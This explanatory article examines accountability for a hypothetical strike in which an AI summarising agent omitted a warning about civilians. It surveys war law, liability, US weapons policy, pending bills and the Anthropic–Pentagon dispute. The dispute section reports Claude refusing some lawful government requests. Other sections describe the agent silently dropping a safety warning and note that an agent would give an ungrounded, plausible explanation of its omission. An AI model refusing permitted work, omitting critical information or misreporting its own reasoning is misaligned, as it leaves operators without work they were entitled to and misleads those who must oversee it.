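The law of armed conflict comes from treaties and from custom, the practice that states accept as binding. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets three main rules for attacks. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts many of its rules as custom.

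*Distinction* allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. A grain store is normally a civilian object, but soldiers had put ammunition in this one, which made it a military objective if destroying it offered a definite military advantage. The strike probably passes this test.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The missing warning matters because the rule depends on what the attacker could expect when deciding. If the staff had given the resident's claim a 30% chance of being true, they would have had to expect an average of 12 people in the cellar (0.3 × 40) instead of almost none. The law doesn't specify how much ammunition justifies a given number of civilian deaths, so the commander might lawfully have gone ahead, but without the warning she couldn't take the risk to those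 people into account.

*Precautions in attack* require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose means and methods that limit civilian harm. The brigade could have watched the cellar door for half an hour, or hit the ammunition trucks on the road instead. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances. The captain probably should have opened the full file if he had time, but this is less clear if he had hundreds of files to finish before a deadline. Software can also make more precautions feasible. Finding every report about one building once took hours and now takes seconds, so a staff with such a tool has less excuse for skipping the search.

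Courts and military manuals judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, not on what an investigation finds later. This standard is harder to apply when a commander's headquarters had a warning in its database but its software removed the warning from the page she saw. No court seems to have decided whether such a warning counts as available to her.

### The commander, the captain and the data team

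None of the three is likely to have committed a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm, and none of them knew that anyone was in the cellar. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, however, accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. A commander who kept relying on the summaries after learning that they left out warnings would be at much greater legal risk, though carelessness alone would still not be enough.

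*Command responsibility* makes commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes only if they knew, or had reason to know, about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The exact test varies between courts. An agent can't commit a crime, and the captain hasn't committed one, so the doctrine doesn't apply, and the commander's own duty to take precautions matters much more.

Military discipline covers more conduct, because under US military law an officer can be guilty of dereliction of duty through negligence alone. If brigade rules required reviewers to open the full file, the captain broke them. He has a fairly good defence if the rules required him to review summaries and nothing on the screen showed that the agent had left something out. The data team controlled the direct cause of the omission, but its members may not have realised that shortening a summary made them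 part of a targeting decision. An inquiry should also ask who let them change a targeting agent's prompt without a second check.

A similar failure happened without a language model. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on a no-strike list, but the crew had taken off without that information, and a fault on board kept them from receiving it in flight. After investigating, US Central Command concluded that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict, but that the attack wasn't a war crime because they hadn't meant to hit a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative punishments and nobody faced criminal charges. The people involved in the strike on the grain store would probably face similar consequences.

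### The companies and the state

Relatives of the dead would find it very hard to win a lawsuit in an American court against the companies that made the AI. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives sued both the United States and the makers of the ship's Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected all the claims, because US law doesn't allow damages for the military's combat activities and the court extended that protection to the manufacturers.

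A second defence protects suppliers whose equipment follows government instructions. Under the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, the government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have met them, and the supplier must have warned the government about dangers that only the supplier knew of. This defence suits a helicopter better than an AI platform, because if the department accepted the company's standard approval screen, it may never have specified how the screen should show civilian warnings. The third condition gives a model developer a good reason to disclose how often its models leave things out.

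The department has more power over the companies than victims do. It can withhold payment, end a contract, or sue a vendor that lied about its test results. But all of this depends on the contract, and the companies will blame things they didn't control. After the Minab school strike, Palantir said it wasn't responsible for the underlying data. In the grain store case, the data was correct, but a user's instruction removed it from the summary. The company would have a similar argument there, though its choice to hide the remarks would weaken it.

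State responsibility best fits a failure spread across several offices. A state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, including acts that break orders, and it must make reparation for breaches of international law. Investigators can look at the patrol, the data team and the commander together, without finding one person who knew enough. But they still have to show a breach, and if the staff did everything feasible, the deaths would be lawful.

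Responsibility is hard to enforce because few courts can hear a claim against a state over combat, and governments often pay without accepting blame. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians killed when a US warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, but it did not admit legal liability. The settlement compensated the families without establishing what future crews should do differently.

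### Weapons have a directive, planning software mostly has guidance

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States also reviews new weapons, under its own policy. On a narrow reading, an agent that writes summaries needs no such review because it can't hurt anyone by itself. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued for a broader reading that covers decision-support systems, since they affect whom a force attacks. The broader reading seems more sensible for software that is part of targeting, because it would make little sense to review a missile but not the tool that helped choose its target.

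Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's main policy on autonomous weapons, doesn't fill this gap. The directive, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The brigade's agent needs neither approval because it doesn't select or engage targets. Even a semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets that a person has selected, is usually exempt from the senior review.

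The 2023 version was still the basis for debate in mid-2026. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A better definition would still leave out most planning software.

The department has ethical principles for that software from 2020 and an implementation plan from 2022, which GAO found unfinished. Under these documents, people should be able to trace and govern AI systems, but an outsider can hardly enforce that. The law of armed conflict still binds everyone who uses the software, but there is no compulsory check before they start using it.

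Mandatory reviews can be quick. According to a Pentagon announcement in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should generally take ten days once the reviewers have the necessary information. Safety reviewers don't have to repeat a review unless a material change creates a new risk. That rule is reasonable for hardware, but it is harder to apply to AI agents because adding one sentence to an agent's prompt can be a material change.

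### What Congress is considering

The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act* (S. 4697), which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the U.S. Senate on 8 June 2026, would make a "designated commander" accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed. The bill would also require records detailed enough for a later legal review, and a new review whenever a system's algorithms, mission or surroundings changed materially.

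It may not cover the brigade's agent, even though it refers to AI that recommends "targets or courses of action", because it applies only to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Section 10 exempts systems that aren't weapon systems from most of the requirements. The same section exempts systems whose only purpose and outcome is to identify potential targets, though these would still need testing. A lawyer could argue that an agent built into a weapon's targeting software is part of that weapon, but an agent that only summarises files would almost certainly not be covered.

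The bill also defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the system. If a whole theatre shares the software, this could be a general who had never heard of the grain store. Naming one person would prevent people from shifting the blame, but that person might be the wrong one to hold responsible.

Other proposals overlap with Schiff's bill. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes a bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand that would require senior approval for certain "high-consequence actions" involving AI. That bill could apply to decision support more directly than Schiff's does, depending on how it defines those actions. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly won a provision in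 the Senate's annual defence bill to keep human authority over lethal force.

That defence bill has the best chance of becoming law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would write the directive's review process into law. It would also require records of target selection data and logic, and a repository of failures and near misses. The draft, which largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would give the Pentagon's operational test office more work, while the same year's budget request would cut the office's funds by two-thirds.

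The House passed its own version by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. It includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. The programme covers AI systems in general, so the grain store incident could fall under it even if the agent isn't a weapon. The Senate's version stalled a week earlier, when a vote to begin debate failed. In early December negotiators still hadn't released a final text, though Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that it could come within days. It was unclear which AI provisions would survive.

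If they don't, the subject will probably come back. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes that Democrats won both chambers in November and that Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee from January. Schiff would have to reintroduce his bill, because unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress begins. Even a law might not be enough. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* argues that Congress can make an unwilling administration obey such requirements only by using its other powers, such as control of money.

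### International declarations

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in the Geneva Conventions, has urged states to adopt new treaty rules that ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users can't sufficiently predict, and restrict the rest. It has not asked for a ban on decision support tools. It accepts that they can help commanders protect civilians by bringing more information together, but insists that they should support human judgement rather than replace it. On that view, the brigade could use its agent if the captain had the time and information to disagree with it.

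The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, most closely fits the grain store case. It covers military AI in general, and its measures include auditable methods, defined uses, testing throughout a system's life and training against automation bias. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but it isn't legally binding.

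Support from the United States and China has declined over the three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Both countries endorsed the statement from the first summit, held in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the second summit's statement, in Seoul in 2024, and neither country signed the declaration from the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain, number 79/239, in December 2024. It affirms that international law applies at every stage of such a system's life, which would include later changes to its prompt. The resolution doesn't bind states. Its main value is probably that governments can less easily claim that nobody had thought about audits or testing.

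### Is there a responsibility gap?

Even when lawyers have finished with a case, people may still ask whether anyone deserves blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", and Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Applied to an agent in a headquarters, the argument runs like this:

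1. People deserve blame for a death only if they had some control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody could foresee or control what the agent would leave out of this summary.
3. The agent can't deserve blame, because it can't understand or answer for what it did.
4. So nobody deserves blame for the deaths.
5. It is wrong to fight in a way that leaves nobody to blame for civilian deaths.
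6. So armed forces should not use such agents when they decide on strikes.

The second premise is false in the grain store case, because the data team's instruction made the omission quite predictable. The argument is stronger if nobody gave that instruction and the model left the sentence out.

The usual reply is that commanders are responsible for how they use their tools. An artillery commander can't foresee where each shell will land, but she knows that shells scatter and must allow for it. Similarly, a commander who knows that agents omit warnings is responsible for deciding to rely on one, even if she can't predict which warning it will omit. For most decision support, this reply probably defeats the argument, because someone always decides whether to rely on the agent.

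The case for holding a commander responsible weakens when nobody has measured the AI agent's errors. Gunners know how widely their shells scatter, but she doesn't know how often the agent fails. Relying on it might be reasonable if it dropped one warning about civilians in 10,000, but would be reckless if it dropped one in ten. Without knowing the rate, she can still refuse to use the agent, unless her superiors have ordered her to use it and set a pace that is impossible without it. In that case, most of the blame falls on the superiors who gave the order.

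Holding the commander responsible is also harder to justify when many people each make a small and fairly reasonable choice. The officers wanted shorter summaries, the data team shortened them, the company kept the screen uncluttered, and the captain followed the procedure. Putting all the responsibility on the commander gives the public someone to blame but may be unfair. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", where the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

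The fifth premise is also open to doubt. A freak gust of wind can carry a bomb onto a house and leave nobody to blame, yet few people conclude from this that bombing is wrong. Unlike a gust of wind, an agent can be tested beforehand. If an army could have found an agent's fault by testing and chose not to, the people who made that choice can be held responsible for it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

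A supplier might try to prevent some of these problems by restricting how customers use its model. Anthropic's attempt to keep two such restrictions led to a court case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which relays Anthropic's court petition, the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In September it insisted on "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

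Anthropic argued that today's models aren't reliable enough to select and engage targets without a person, and that large-scale AI surveillance threatens Americans' privacy. It also says the government punished it for its public views on AI safety.

The department's main argument was that commanders couldn't be certain Claude would perform a lawful task when they needed it. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to the Pentagon, notes that, according to the court record, Claude refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. This concern is serious because a refusal during an operation can also lead to deaths. But the refusals are a different problem from the two contractual limits, because none of the refused tasks is obviously surveillance of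 Americans or autonomous killing.

On 4 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the courts have so far split. In August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under one of them, which mainly concerns hostile sabotage. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), she found that the government wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising it.

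The second law is broader. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under it by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority found it enough that the company might alter Claude to block tasks the department considered authorised. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, said that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" isn't the kind of risk the law covers.

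The department can therefore keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in their defence work. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case and that the government opposed this on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and the court had not announced a decision on the request by then.

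#### Should a supplier's contract limit military use?

The best argument for such limits is that developers know a lot about where their models fail. A crane maker states a maximum load, and a buyer who exceeds it does so knowingly. Limits in a contract can also take effect years before Congress passes a law.

The best argument against limits set by private vendors is that voters can remove a government but not a company's board. These limits can also change with the company's owners. They may only move the work elsewhere, because the department has several cleared vendors and can choose the one with the fewest conditions.

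Some limits on how a military can use a model rest on technical claims about its reliability, and tests can show when these limits have become too strict or too loose. Others rule out uses that are lawful but objectionable. These are political judgements, which Congress has a stronger claim to make, though nothing obliges a company to sell its product for every lawful purpose. Both kinds of limit do less harm if the buyer knows about them in advance than if an officer discovers them 46 hours into the work.

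A supplier can reasonably offer a product on such terms, and a government can reasonably refuse them and buy something else. The two sides disagree most sharply about whether the government may also stop its contractors from using the product in defence work. The department argues that a refusal inside a contractor's system can hurt an operation as much as one inside the department's own. Anthropic responds that, on this reading, the law would cover almost any contractor whose product has limits.

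Neither of Anthropic's two limits would have saved the people in the cellar, because a human approved the strike. Other contract terms would have been more useful in that case. The department could require suppliers to disclose known error rates, announce every model update, allow independent tests and keep full logs.

### The records an inquiry would need

An inquiry into the grain store strike would have to establish why the warning disappeared and who could have noticed. For that it would need:

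- the exact model version and prompt, with the name of whoever last changed them and when;
- every record the agent retrieved, so that investigators can see whether it had the patrol's report at all;
- the summary as the captain saw it, including what the screen hid behind a link;
- what the captain opened and for how long, and any doubts he raised;
- the commander's approval, with the legal advice and the alternatives she considered.

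With these records, investigators could run the agent again, and they would need many runs because its answers vary. Suppose they ran the file 200 times with the data team's instruction and 200 times without it, and the warning disappeared in 190 runs with the instruction and 12 without. The instruction would then be the main cause, but the model would also have a fault that dropped the warning in about one run in 17 even without the instruction.

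This works only if the old model still exists. A vendor may have retired it, or the department may have ordered its removal, as it did with Claude. Contracts should therefore require the supplier to keep a usable copy of any model that contributed to a strike until inquiries into that strike end.

Asking the agent why it left out the warning is no substitute, because it would generate a plausible explanation without consulting a record of what caused the omission.

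The text records would take up little space. If each target file were 50,000 tokens, at about four bytes per token, 1,000 files would need about 200 megabytes. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, because one complete log would reveal sources, methods and legal advice together. The brigade shouldn't hold the only copy of the log, since its members have the most to lose from it. An office outside the chain of command could keep a sealed copy.

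MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since September 2026, the Pentagon has required software teams to record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. The requirement covers software development, not the software's use in operations. Officers who approve strikes need a record that is at least as good.

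Detailed logs can also make people more guarded. A captain who knows that prosecutors will read every click may open each file for a few seconds to look diligent, or stop typing his doubts into the system. The US military has dealt with a similar problem after aircraft accidents by running two investigations. One looks for causes, and the military protects what witnesses tell it in confidence. The other gathers evidence for discipline and lawsuits. This could work for strikes too, as long as both investigations start from the same unaltered logs.
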